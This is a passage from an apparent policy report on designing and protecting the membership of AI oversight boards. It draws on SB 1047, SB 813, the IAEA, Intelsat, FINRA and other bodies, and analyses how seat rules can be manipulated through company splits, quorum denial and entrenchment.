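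The first argument for flexible mandates is that the leading firms change quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year the Frontier Model Forum began, and by September 2026 xAI was signing the White House Accord alongside Google and OpenAI. A charter from early 2023 that named the leading developers would have left xAI out, and might have given a permanent seat to a company that later stopped training large models.

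The expertise a board needs can change just as fast. In 2024 California's legislature planned expert seats for AI safety, the security of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei listed four risks that he said every powerful model should be tested for. Three of them (cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of control) fit the 2024 seats reasonably well. The fourth, AI that automates AI research, had no seat of its own, though an academic member might have known about it.

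The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the same committee that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, and that a standing body could keep them current. This is a good argument for flexible rules, but flexible rules don't require flexible seats, because a board could keep the same 22 seats for ten years and still rewrite its tests every month.

Rapid turnover among leading firms is a strong reason not to name companies in a charter. It is a much weaker reason to leave the balance between industry and independents open, because developers will have an interest in lenient rules whichever of them is ahead. A flexible mandate also requires someone to decide how to allocate seats, and a group that fears losing its seat will want to know who that is.

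### California's Board of Frontier Models

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation:

- a member of the open-source community
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure
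- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two people of any background. On 26 August, two days before the Assembly passed the bill, Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) noted a new round of amendments that appeared to affect only the board's composition.

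The state's Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations and guidance, but they would have needed the board's approval to take effect. They would have included annual updates to the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, so the board could have vetoed changes to which models were regulated.

The list of categories would have constrained the governor less than it seems to. The governor's five appointees would have been a majority of the nine-member board, and every member would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. If the open-source member voted against the governor's wishes, the governor could have dismissed that person and nominated another from the same community. The bill also forbade members to take instructions from anyone, which is hard to reconcile with letting an appointer dismiss them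 at will.

The industry category was also oddly narrow, because members could have no financial interest in any entity the board regulated. Since employees of a large developer are paid by a regulated entity, the industry seat would presumably have gone to someone from a smaller company or to a former executive who had sold their shares.

The same bill used a looser design for a second body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The California Legislature set how many members each official would appoint (eight for the secretary of the Government Operations Agency and three for each house's leader), but not how many would come from each category. The members had to come from universities and national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups, technical experts and, as necessary, state departments, but one labour representative would have been enough. This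 was probably sensible for a group that would write one report and had no power over companies.

Newsom objected in his veto that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. His objection had nothing to do with the board's seats, and the board could not have solved the problem. The bill let the agency change the threshold for computing power but not the separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

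### How SB 813 lost its commission

California's next attempt, SB 813, went through three designs. The 2025 version, reproduced with the bill's later texts on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The attorney general would have considered each applicant's "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but the bill reserved no seats on the organisations' boards. Three consumer and children's groups jointly opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave the attorney general too little direction. Trade associations complained that it shut out industry. When a mandate is this open, both sides can reasonably fear how someone will use it.

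By June 2026 the bill included a proposal for a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would write standards for AI auditors to apply. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose a meaningful share of the members. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author agreed on 1 July to let each house appoint one member.

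| Seat | Appointer in June | Appointer after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who studies AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | Held by the president of the state accountancy board | Governor, who must choose a practising accountant |
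| Attorney general | Held by office | Held by office |

The governor lost two appointments but gained the accountancy seat, and so still chose four of the seven members. That seat would also now go to a member of the accountancy profession instead of the head of a state regulator. The profession sells audits, and the commission would write audit standards.

The two business seats show that reserving a seat for a category can guarantee little about who fills it. They were open to any business that "develops or deploys" AI, which would include a bank with a chatbot, so neither had to go to a company that builds frontier models. A business with exactly 100 workers qualified for neither seat.

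The law that Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes the commission, although the site's summary still described one on 15 September. The law instead tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework and mentions working groups but no commission.

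The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records a decision to pass the bill with amendments "to remove contingency language". That language had made the bill depend on the passage of a separate bill on AI auditors. The amended bill still included the commission and a clause that would have transferred its work to a planned e-safety commission if another bill created one. By 24 August, the bill no longer contained the commission or that clause.

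The Assembly's later floor analyses describe the new arrangement but don't explain why it replaced the old one. One plausible reason is cost. The Appropriations Committee had expected costs "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars", according to CalMatters, partly because the commission would have had to hire AI experts to turn advice into standards. Another plausible reason is the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In reply, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had suggested building the commission more fully into its host agency or having working groups draft the standards. The final law relies on an agency and working groups, so the objection probably had some influence, though this is an inference.

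Dropping the commission hurt some groups more than others. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Workers and civil society, which would each have had a vote on the commission, are now among the parties the agency must consult "as appropriate". The agency makes the decisions, and the governor appoints its secretary. Supporters of fixed shares would predict this outcome, since the weaker groups lost their places and the governor's side gained control.

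The outcome did reduce opposition to the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 to 7 and accepted the final one by 37 to 0. But the law also doesn't require any company to hire a verification organisation, which gave opponents another reason not to vote against it.

### A federal board that depended on one official

The US Department of Homeland Security had a more flexible mandate for its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which was created to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. An executive order from President Biden told Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas to include experts from the private sector, academia and government, as appropriate, but set no numbers. Mayorkas announced 22 founding members in April 2024.

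Mayorkas used this freedom to recruit well-known people quickly. Thirteen of the 22 members were chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, researchers, a governor and a mayor. He said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of open models. In November the department published a framework, developed with the board, on the responsibilities of AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators.

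On 20 January 2025, the first day of the Trump administration, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, and Trump revoked Biden's order. The board appears to have ended then, less than nine months after it began.

Reserved seats alone would not have kept the board in existence, because a new secretary could have dismissed the holders of 22 fixed seats just as easily, and a president can revoke an order that lists membership categories as quickly as one that doesn't. The board would have needed a statute and some protection for its members against dismissal. But its members only gave advice, and Congress probably would not have wanted to protect a group of chief executives in this way.

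### How the nuclear agency keeps technical leaders on its board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it for military use, reserves some of its board seats for states that meet a criterion, without naming the states. Its board has 35 members. Under Article VI of its statute, the outgoing board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced state from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. There are usually 13 designated members, who serve for one year. The agency's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two years under regional quotas.

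The 13 designated states can't run the agency alone, because an ordinary decision takes 18 votes if everyone votes. Together they can block the budget, which needs two thirds, or 24 votes, so any 12 members can stop it.

In principle, a country that overtakes its neighbours can have a seat within a year without an amendment to the statute, but politics can influence how the board applies the criterion. In 1977 the board stopped designating South Africa, a major uranium producer, as Africa's most advanced state and designated Egypt instead. Opposition to apartheid explains this better than any sudden change in nuclear technology. Many people would defend the decision, but it shows that a technical test gives only limited protection when the people who apply it have other aims.

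Changing the number of seats has been much harder than changing who holds them. The original statute provided seats for the five most advanced states. Amendments raised this to nine in 1973 and to ten in 1989, after China had joined. In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43, but two thirds of the member states must also ratify it, and 27 years later it still had not taken effect. By then the agency had grown to about 180 members, but the board still had 35 seats.

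An AI body could borrow the IAEA's annual designation. Each year, it might reserve three of ten industry seats for the developers with the most capable models and let the rest compete for the other seven. Letting the outgoing board fill the reserved seats, as the IAEA does, would be risky because the leading developers would help decide whether a newcomer had overtaken them. It would be better for the independent members to choose, using test results the board had already published.

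### How Intelsat tied votes to use

Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites, replaced negotiated shares with a formula in 1973. Under the temporary arrangements in place from 1964, the negotiated American share was 61%. The permanent agreement that followed set each member's investment share equal to its share of all use of the satellites, measured by the charges it had paid over the previous six months. Intelsat recalculated the shares at least once a year. Members whose shares rose paid in more capital, and those whose shares fell got some back.

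Votes on the board were proportional to investment shares, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. Small members could pool their shares to qualify for a joint seat. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes those supporters held.

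If the five hypothetical developers adopted the cap, A's 52 votes would fall to 40 and the others would gain three each, giving B 24, C 16, D 12 and E 8. A could still block any decision that needed two thirds, because the other four would have only 60 votes. On Intelsat's board, which had more than 20 governors, the second route required the support of all but three, so even the largest member needed three allies to block a decision. That rule would be absurd on a board of five, because two members could approve a decision. Requiring all but one would let B, C, D and E overrule A.

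By the late 1990s the American share of Intelsat had fallen to about a fifth because other countries were using the satellites more. The United States had built the system largely on its own terms, then lost its dominance gradually, without a new negotiation each time its share fell. This is the best historical evidence that a formula can move power away from a founder. But it is only one case, and the United States wanted other countries to join a network that was much less useful without them. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

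Forethought has proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. Its detailed plan, which gives the United States 52% of the votes, resembles the negotiated shares of 1964 more than the 1973 formula. Under that formula, if American customers paid 35% of the charges for using the project's models, the United States would have 35% of the votes. Intelsat's rule for important decisions would also favour the United States less. Forethought's plan would require both two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Under Intelsat's second route, any six members of a board of those nine could decide, even without the United States.

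The United States would have little reason to accept shares based on use at the start, when it would supply most of the technology. It might accept a formula that took effect after ten years. Use is a better basis for sharing the costs of a service than for controlling its risks, because countries that depend heavily on a model may be the least willing to switch it off.

Applying the formula to a body that only oversees developers would be even worse. If "use" meant the number of models a developer submitted for testing, A could gain votes by submitting dozens of trivial ones.

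### Designs in between

Guaranteed minimums stop a formula from leaving a group without a seat. Under D'Hondt, an apportionment method that tends to favour large parties, the five developers' ten seats go 6-2-1-1-0. If each developer gets one seat first and D'Hondt allots the other five, the result is 5-2-1-1-1. E gets a seat and A loses its majority of the industry seats. The guarantee works only while there are few developers. Ten developers would use up all ten seats, leaving none for the formula to allot, and with eleven there would be too few seats to meet the guarantee.

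A minimum can also be too small to matter. California's working groups must include AI safety experts, but a group with two of them and 20 company engineers would satisfy the law. Where a body votes, the minimum number of seats for a group should be large enough to block some decisions that the group cares about.

**Formulas that update on a schedule** keep the founders' relative sizes from determining seats forever. They also make it harder for a majority to redistribute seats during a dispute, since everyone knows the date of the next recalculation. The drawback is that if updates come every two years, a developer that takes the lead a month after one has to wait 23 months for the next. More frequent updates shorten the wait but make the board less stable. A charter could require yearly recalculation and let each developer gain or lose at most one seat at a time. A company whose entitlement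 jumped from one seat to four would then need three years to get them all.

**Changes triggered by membership** can end seats that founders need at the beginning but shouldn't keep. Thomas would end each founding developer's own seat once membership passes a set size. This works if somebody else controls admission. If the founders control it and the trigger is 12 members, they can keep their seats by stopping admissions at 11. A charter should therefore add a time limit, so that the founders' seats end when the twelfth member joins or after four years, whichever comes first.

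When people can't agree on how to allocate seats, those who favor the current allocation can normally keep it by blocking an amendment. If the allocation has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The 2025 version of SB 813 applied this idea to its private certifiers, whose approval would have lapsed after three years unless the attorney general renewed it.

Letting the whole body expire is dangerous. On a board of 12 independents and ten industry members, renewal by two thirds would take 15 votes, so eight industry members who preferred no oversight could end it by voting no. A safer charter would let only the division of industry seats expire and would say what replaces it. If the replacement were equal seats, C, D and E would each have two and could wait for the deadline. Letting the independent members divide the seats would leave every developer less sure of the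 outcome and more willing to compromise.

A fixed independent majority with flexible industry seats prevents industry from taking control, the most damaging change, while letting industry representation adjust as firms rise and fall. The charter has to fix either the number of seats for each group or the ratio between them. If it guaranteed 15 independent seats but let industry seats grow with membership, the sixteenth industry member would give industry a majority. Fixing the ratio at three to two avoids this but makes the board unwieldy, since 20 industry members would need 30 independents. Fixing the totals at 15 independent and 10 industry seats is simpler.

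With those totals, the independents can lose two votes and still outvote industry, whether A holds two industry seats or six. The charter can therefore safely leave the division of industry seats to an election or formula. The design depends on a strict definition of "independent", which the charter should fix as firmly as the totals. The charter would also need to guarantee small developers a minimum number of seats to protect them from large ones.

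This last design seems the best starting point for a body like the planned Standards Authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the 15 independent seats before launch, give each member developer one seat while there are ten or fewer members, and redivide the remaining seats every year. The three companies may not like this, since each could end up with a single seat. But developers that distrust them, such as Cohere, would have a much better reason to join.

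## How seat rules are manipulated

Redividing the industry seats every year would also give each developer a yearly reason to look larger than it is, or to look like several developers. A company can often do either with paperwork alone.

### Splitting and merging companies

Sainte-Laguë divides the ten industry seats in the running example 5-2-1-1-1. Suppose developer A, with 52% of the computing power, transfers half its computers to a second company that it owns, and no other computing power changes hands. Each of A's companies now has 26%, and dividing by 1, 3 and 5 gives each of them quotients of 26, 8.7 and 5.2. All six quotients exceed E's quotient of 5, so A rises from five seats to six and E loses its only seat.

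Under D'Hondt, A starts with six seats and gains none from the same split. The table shows what happens if A divides into more companies of equal size.

| Companies A divides into | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's seats under Sainte-Laguë | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| A's seats under D'Hondt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A does best under Sainte-Laguë by splitting into seven companies, in which case B and E would each lose a seat. Splitting into four would be a mistake under either method, because A would be sure of only four seats and would have to draw lots with C for a fifth. A developer that knows its rivals' shares can calculate this in a few minutes.

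D'Hondt rewards the opposite tactic, combining lists. If C, D and E enter one joint list, they count as a single developer with 27%. Their quotients of 27, 13.5 and 9 win three seats, one more than the three companies get separately. A drops to five seats and loses its majority of the industry seats. Under Sainte-Laguë, the joint list gains nothing because C, D and E already win three seats separately.

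It seems harsh to describe an open joint list as manipulation, since it mostly corrects the D'Hondt formula's bias against small developers. It becomes a problem if three companies on the list count as one developer under the formula but as three when guaranteed minimum seats are assigned. A charter could let small developers pool their shares but require them to choose whether they count as one developer or as several under all the rules.

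One seat per firm is the easiest rule to exploit. If firm A holds one of five seats, splitting into two firms would give it two of six, and splitting into five would give it five of nine, a majority. The size of the companies doesn't matter, so A could do this with four shell companies if the admission rules let them in.

Company registers and cloud contracts would reveal most of these splits, because the new company would have the same owner, the same data centres and probably the same models. NERC's rule that a company and its affiliates count as one member would stop such splits. A spin-off that has other shareholders but depends on A for its models would be harder to deal with. Thomas wants the supervisor to have the power to designate developers case by case when a new entrant is "plainly structured to evade the rules", and the same power could cover spin-offs. The planned Standards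 Authority has no supervisor, so its members would have to judge one another's corporate structures.

### False identities in weighted voting

Where a charter gives developers weighted votes instead of seats, a developer can still change its voting power by splitting, for example from one company with 52 votes into two with 26 each. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) proves that dividing a member's votes between two identities can at most double its power on either the Banzhaf or the Shapley-Shubik index. The split can also reduce that power, by a factor that grows with the number of members.

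In one example, three members have two votes each and a decision needs all six votes, so each member has a third of the power. If one member splits into two identities with one vote each, each identity has a quarter of the power, and together they have half. If a decision needs only five votes, the same split cuts the member's combined Banzhaf index from a third to a quarter.

In the running example, splitting can also either raise or lower A's power. If A splits into two companies with 26 votes each, its combined Banzhaf index rises from 40% to 57% when a decision needs 75 votes, but falls from 52% to 50% when a decision needs 67.

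These changes matter less for an AI board than they appear to. As long as A's two companies vote together, the same combinations of developers can pass a decision as before. The index changes because its formula treats the two companies as separate voters who might disagree. Aziz and colleagues were mainly interested in systems that divide money according to voting power, and no AI proposal does that.

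A developer can gain power on a board by creating false identities when a rule counts members as well as votes. Suppose a decision needs 51 votes and the support of a majority of developers. Developer A has 52 votes, but it also needs the support of two of the other four developers. If A splits into five companies, it controls five of the nine developers and can pass anything alone. An affiliate rule is therefore even more important for a double majority than for a seat formula.

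Aziz and colleagues also proved that finding a profitable split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. This offers little protection here because a body with five or ten members is small enough to check by computer. According to *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), when several large members split at once, their joint Shapley-Shubik power can't exceed twice their share of the votes, but no such limit exists for the Banzhaf index. Even the Shapley-Shubik limit would not restrain A, because twice its 52% share is more than 100%.

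### Misreporting in a lottery

In a lottery with quotas, people can also gain by misstating which group they belong to. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real panel. Organisers want a ten-person panel on climate policy to match the population, with eight members who are more concerned about climate change and two who are less concerned. But of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only four less.

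A volunteer who is concerned about the climate and says so has an 8 in 96 chance of getting a seat, or about 8%. One who falsely claims to be less concerned is one of five people competing for two seats, and has a 40% chance. If the liar wins a seat, people who really are less concerned lose one of their two. Nobody can check a volunteer's stated opinion, and volunteers can easily guess that people who care less about the climate are less likely to volunteer.

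The selection algorithm affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. In the earlier example of a lottery for two public seats, only one of the 20 volunteers was a woman with technical training. Under the algorithm that keeps chances as equal as possible, each of the five non-technical women had a 7% chance of selection. If one of them falsely claimed technical training, her chance would rise to 32%. If the organisers instead drew any valid pair with equal probability, the same lie would raise her chance from 15% to 24%.

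Flanigan and colleagues proved that under the first algorithm, which is widely used, one volunteer can sometimes guarantee their own selection by lying, however many people volunteer. Minimising the highest selection chance of any volunteer limits the gain from lying but can leave many honest volunteers with no chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a compromise that penalises both very high and very low chances. On seven of nine real panels, it came within 10% of the best possible values for both the highest and the lowest chance. On four of the nine panels, however, the quotas made some volunteer's selection certain under every method.

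de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, developed a practical way to draw uniformly from all valid panels. They proved that the method's resistance to misreporting is close to the best possible as the pool grows, and it worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. Its drawback is that volunteers' chances are less equal.

For an AI board's public seats, organisers could check diplomas and employment, invite more people, and avoid quotas based on opinions. Without such quotas, however, a panel on AI risk could consist mostly of people already worried enough to volunteer.

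### Composition drift among public members

*Composition drift* is a gradual change in the interests of nominally independent members that the seat count does not show. The appointing body can cause it by choosing people with closer ties each time a seat opens. Members who were independent when appointed can also drift if developers offer them directorships, research grants or the prospect of a job.

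The best-known evidence comes from a 2017 review of FINRA's public governors by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors. *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (Waddell, 2017) reports that six of the 13 current and recently departed public governors appeared to have conflicts. They included the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund and a director of the investment firm Blackstone. Another had served as an industry governor before FINRA relabelled them as a public one.

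InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest* (2017) reports that five of the six were still on the 24-person board. If those five had voted with the ten industry governors, they would have had 15 votes, two more than a majority, but there is no evidence that they did. PIABA's members earn their living by suing brokers, and one of its complaints, that some public governors sat on too many corporate boards, is partly about how much time they had for the job. A list from a single year also can't show whether conflicts had increased. The report does show that a board can meet its rule on public seats even when several public governors have close ties to finance.

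Even if independent members acquire ties to developers slowly, those ties could change how a board votes. On a board of 12 independents and 10 industry members, the industry members need only two independents to win a vote if they all vote together. If each independent has a 5% chance each year of acquiring a tie to a developer, there is a 53% chance that at least two will have one after three years.

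A charter could require the board to publish every member's financial interests each year in the same format, so outsiders could compare one year with the next. It could also require someone other than the board to repeat the independence test each year. To stop industry members from being relabelled as independent, the charter could bar anyone who has held an industry seat from holding an independent one for at least five years. This would exclude some useful people, but they could still advise the board or work for it.

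### Blocs formed by shared ownership

Developers and their suppliers own large stakes in one another. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of its for-profit company. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and a year later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Later funding rounds and Anthropic's stock market listing will have changed the percentages.

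These investments connect five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Meta. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are planning the Standards Authority, and Google has a stake in Anthropic. If each company had one vote and two votes could pass a decision, Google and Anthropic could outvote OpenAI whenever they agreed.

However, investors do not necessarily control the developers they hold stakes in. Google earns money if Anthropic does well, so it has a reason to support rules that suit Anthropic. Anthropic has no matching reason to help Google, though it depends on Google and Amazon because it rents much of its computing power from them. These companies also compete for customers, and Microsoft has invested in two rivals whose interests often conflict. The companies therefore seem less likely to form a permanent bloc than to ally on particular subjects, such as rules that would raise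 the cost of data centres.

An affiliate rule would probably miss most of these ties. FINRA presumes control at 20% of a company's voting stock, and Google's 14% carried no votes. An AI charter could set a lower threshold, perhaps 10% of a company's value in shares of any kind, voting or not, and add a test for suppliers that provide more than a quarter of a developer's computing power. Companies linked above either threshold could keep their own seats but count as one developer under any rule that requires support from several. Otherwise, requiring each elected governor to have votes from three developers would not restrain a developer that owned large parts of two others.

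If the board published its votes, outsiders could see whether companies linked by shared ownership voted together more often than others. The most informative votes would be those on which the linked companies' commercial interests differed, because companies with similar products may agree without any influence from a shared owner.

### Adding seats

Whoever can change the size of a board may be able to change its majority without removing anyone. On a board of 12 independent members and 10 industry members, adding three nominally independent members who sided with industry would give industry 13 of 25 votes. If the board had 15 independent members instead of 12, industry would need six such additions to gain a majority, with 16 of 31 votes.

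People who add seats to a board could say they want to broaden representation, and this might be true. Three new seats for start-ups, universities and consumers sound like an improvement, and at first nobody can be sure how the new members will vote. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for up to six more Supreme Court justices. He cited the workload of elderly judges, but the Court had been striking down his laws, and Congress refused.

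Removing seats can have the same effect. When FINRA cut its public seats from 13 to 11 and kept 10 for industry, perhaps for innocent reasons, the public governors could no longer win a vote on their own.

With fixed totals, both changes require an amendment. If the founders prefer a fixed ratio, which leaves room to grow, they could delay any increase until after the next round of appointments. This would make the tactic much less useful to someone trying to win a particular vote.

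### Leaving seats empty

An appointing official who can't control a board may be able to stop it from acting by leaving it without a *quorum*, the minimum number of members who must take part. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reports that President Trump dismissed its three Democrats on 27 January 2025. One Republican seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams remained. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, tells Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board can't conduct business at the board level without three members.

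In April 2026 the agency's staff still published a report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant and sometimes sweeps up Americans' messages too. The law was due to expire later that month. The staff concluded that Section 702 remained valuable and that compliance had improved, and they warned that making too few searches for Americans' information could cause the government to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that this emphasis was unusual for a watchdog that had concentrated on misuse.

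The staff worked under rules that the full board had adopted in October 2024 for operating without a quorum. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. They had long wanted tighter limits on Section 702, so they would probably have disliked its conclusions whoever wrote it. The conclusions may be correct, but no colleague with access to the same classified material could publish a dissent, and allowing such dissents is much of the reason for having five members.

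In November 2026, a lawyer for two of the dismissed members told a federal appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office to make it independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). By then the board had lacked a quorum for almost 22 months, so even a victory would come too late for the debate over Section 702 in April.

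This can happen without dismissals. The same board was dormant under President Obama because he had nominated only two members and the Senate had not acted on them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that the two would not have made a quorum even if confirmed. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, also lost its quorum in January 2025. It could not issue rulings for about 11 months while cases piled up, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Senate Restores NLRB Quorum*.

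Members can also prevent a quorum by staying away. If a board of 12 independents and ten industry members uses FINRA's rule that a majority must attend, a meeting needs 12 people. If all ten industry members boycott it, the absence of one independent can prevent the meeting. With 15 independents and ten industry members, the quorum is 13, so a boycotted meeting could still go ahead with two independents absent.

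Counting only filled seats towards the quorum would let a board with many vacancies keep working, but it could also let one group meet without the others. If six of the 12 independent seats were empty, a quorum would be nine of the 16 remaining members, and the ten industry members could meet it alone. A charter should therefore base the quorum on all seats, filled or empty, and name reserve members in advance to take over any seat left empty for 90 days. It should also limit what staff can do without a quorum. Finishing tests and publishing the results seems reasonable, but making policy recommendations in the board's name does not.

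### Money, access and staff

A developer that controls a board's budget, access to models or choice of staff may not need any of these tactics. If the five developers funded a $100 million budget in proportion to their computing power, A would pay $52 million. It could influence a decision by hinting that it might not renew its funding, and voting records would not show that influence.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit rating agencies' practice of charging the companies whose bonds they rate, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They therefore want neutral money to pay for safety specifications, developers to pay only for shared testing infrastructure (perhaps through MLCommons), and public-interest institutions to do the evaluations. They call this separation the structural answer to "what board composition alone has never delivered".

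Thomas would keep these functions in one organisation and fund them with his levy on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those who run foreign or open models on American computers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. If that spending were $200 billion and the limits were 0.04% and 0.06%, the budget would be between $80 million and $120 million. Neither A nor the supervisor, which approves the budget, could cut it below the lower limit.

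Thomas's levy would still use the industry's money to pay for writing the rules, which Nguyen and colleagues want to prevent. Their plan would remove that influence, but they don't identify who would provide neutral money instead. Congress could provide it, but Thomas considers its appropriations unstable, and by his estimate of what good engineers cost, the federal testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for only ten. Charitable donors could too, though some may own shares in developers.

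If Congress passes a law, the better arrangement would probably be a levy that pays for infrastructure and testing, with a fixed share going to a separate trust for writing specifications. That would not fully satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, but no developer could decide how much the specification writers receive. A voluntary body can't impose a levy, but the Standards Authority's founders could pay into an irrevocable trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board.

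Funding is of little use if evaluators can't examine the models. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's last report can provide the next model late or with fewer features. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that tie multi-year funding to multi-year access, including access to models that developers use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. A charter could add a public log of when evaluators asked for access and when they got it. Developers would sometimes have good reasons for a delay, such as a security problem, but they would struggle to justify repeated delays after critical reports.

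Staff may be the hardest to protect, because developers employ so many of the people who can do the work. For example, an engineer on loan from A might settle the most important definition in a draft rule before any governor sees it. Thomas expects full-time employees to become loyal to the organisation that pays them, and would use engineers on loan only to keep the technical committees up to date. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a stable career, with scholarships for people who agree to serve and conflict-of-interest rules that stop it from becoming a route to a job at a developer.

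An evaluator who hopes to work for company A next year has a reason to go easy on it now. The organisation can weaken that reason by paying evaluators close to what A would pay. A waiting period before employees can join a company they have tested would weaken it further, but it would also deter some applicants, so the organisation would probably have to pay departing employees during the wait. For engineers on loan, the organisation could publish the employer of everyone who worked on a draft and bar the engineers from working on any rule that affects their own company differently from its rivals.

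## How a board's first membership becomes permanent

Someone has to choose a board's first members before its own appointment rules can work, and those members usually have more say over later membership than anyone who joins afterwards. *Entrenchment* means that members can block changes to the rules that gave them their seats, and founders can create it without planning to.

Suppose developers A, B and C set up a multi-developer body. They write the charter, including the procedure for amending it, then take the first industry seats, pick the first independent members and decide which other companies may join. D and E can accept these terms or stay out. If they join and later ask for a new division of seats, the founders can vote against it. The table shows how large the membership must be before newcomers can amend the charter without any founder's support, if each developer has one vote.

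| Votes needed to amend | Members needed, including the three founders |
|---|---|
| More than half | 7 |
| Two thirds | 9 |
| Three quarters | 12 |
| 85% | 20 |

Only a handful of companies train models large enough for Thomas's membership test, so even a two-thirds rule could protect the founders for years.

The founders' influence can also continue through the independents they chose. Under Thomas's double-approval rule, a new independent needs support from a majority of the sitting independents. If there are 12 and outgoing members vote on their successors, six like-minded members can reject every candidate who thinks differently from them. They can't appoint their own candidate without other votes, but over several rounds of appointments the others would probably compromise more often than not.

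### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives each member country a *quota* that sets how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Major decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has roughly 16%, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*, so all the other members together are about one point short of the threshold.

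In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that shifted about six percentage points of quota towards emerging economies and other under-represented members. The US government had helped negotiate the reform, which left the US veto in place. But Congress also had to approve it, and Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reports that this took more than five years. The reform came into force on 26 January 2016. A country with a veto can hold up a change that its own government supports because its legislature doesn't act.

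In December 2023, under the sixteenth and latest completed review, the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, worth about $320 billion in total (IMF, 2023). Because all quotas would rise by the same proportion, the United States would keep its veto and no country would gain power relative to the others, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Japan would still have 6.47% of quotas and China 6.40%, although China's economy is more than four times as large as Japan's. Belgium and the Netherlands together would still have a larger share than India.

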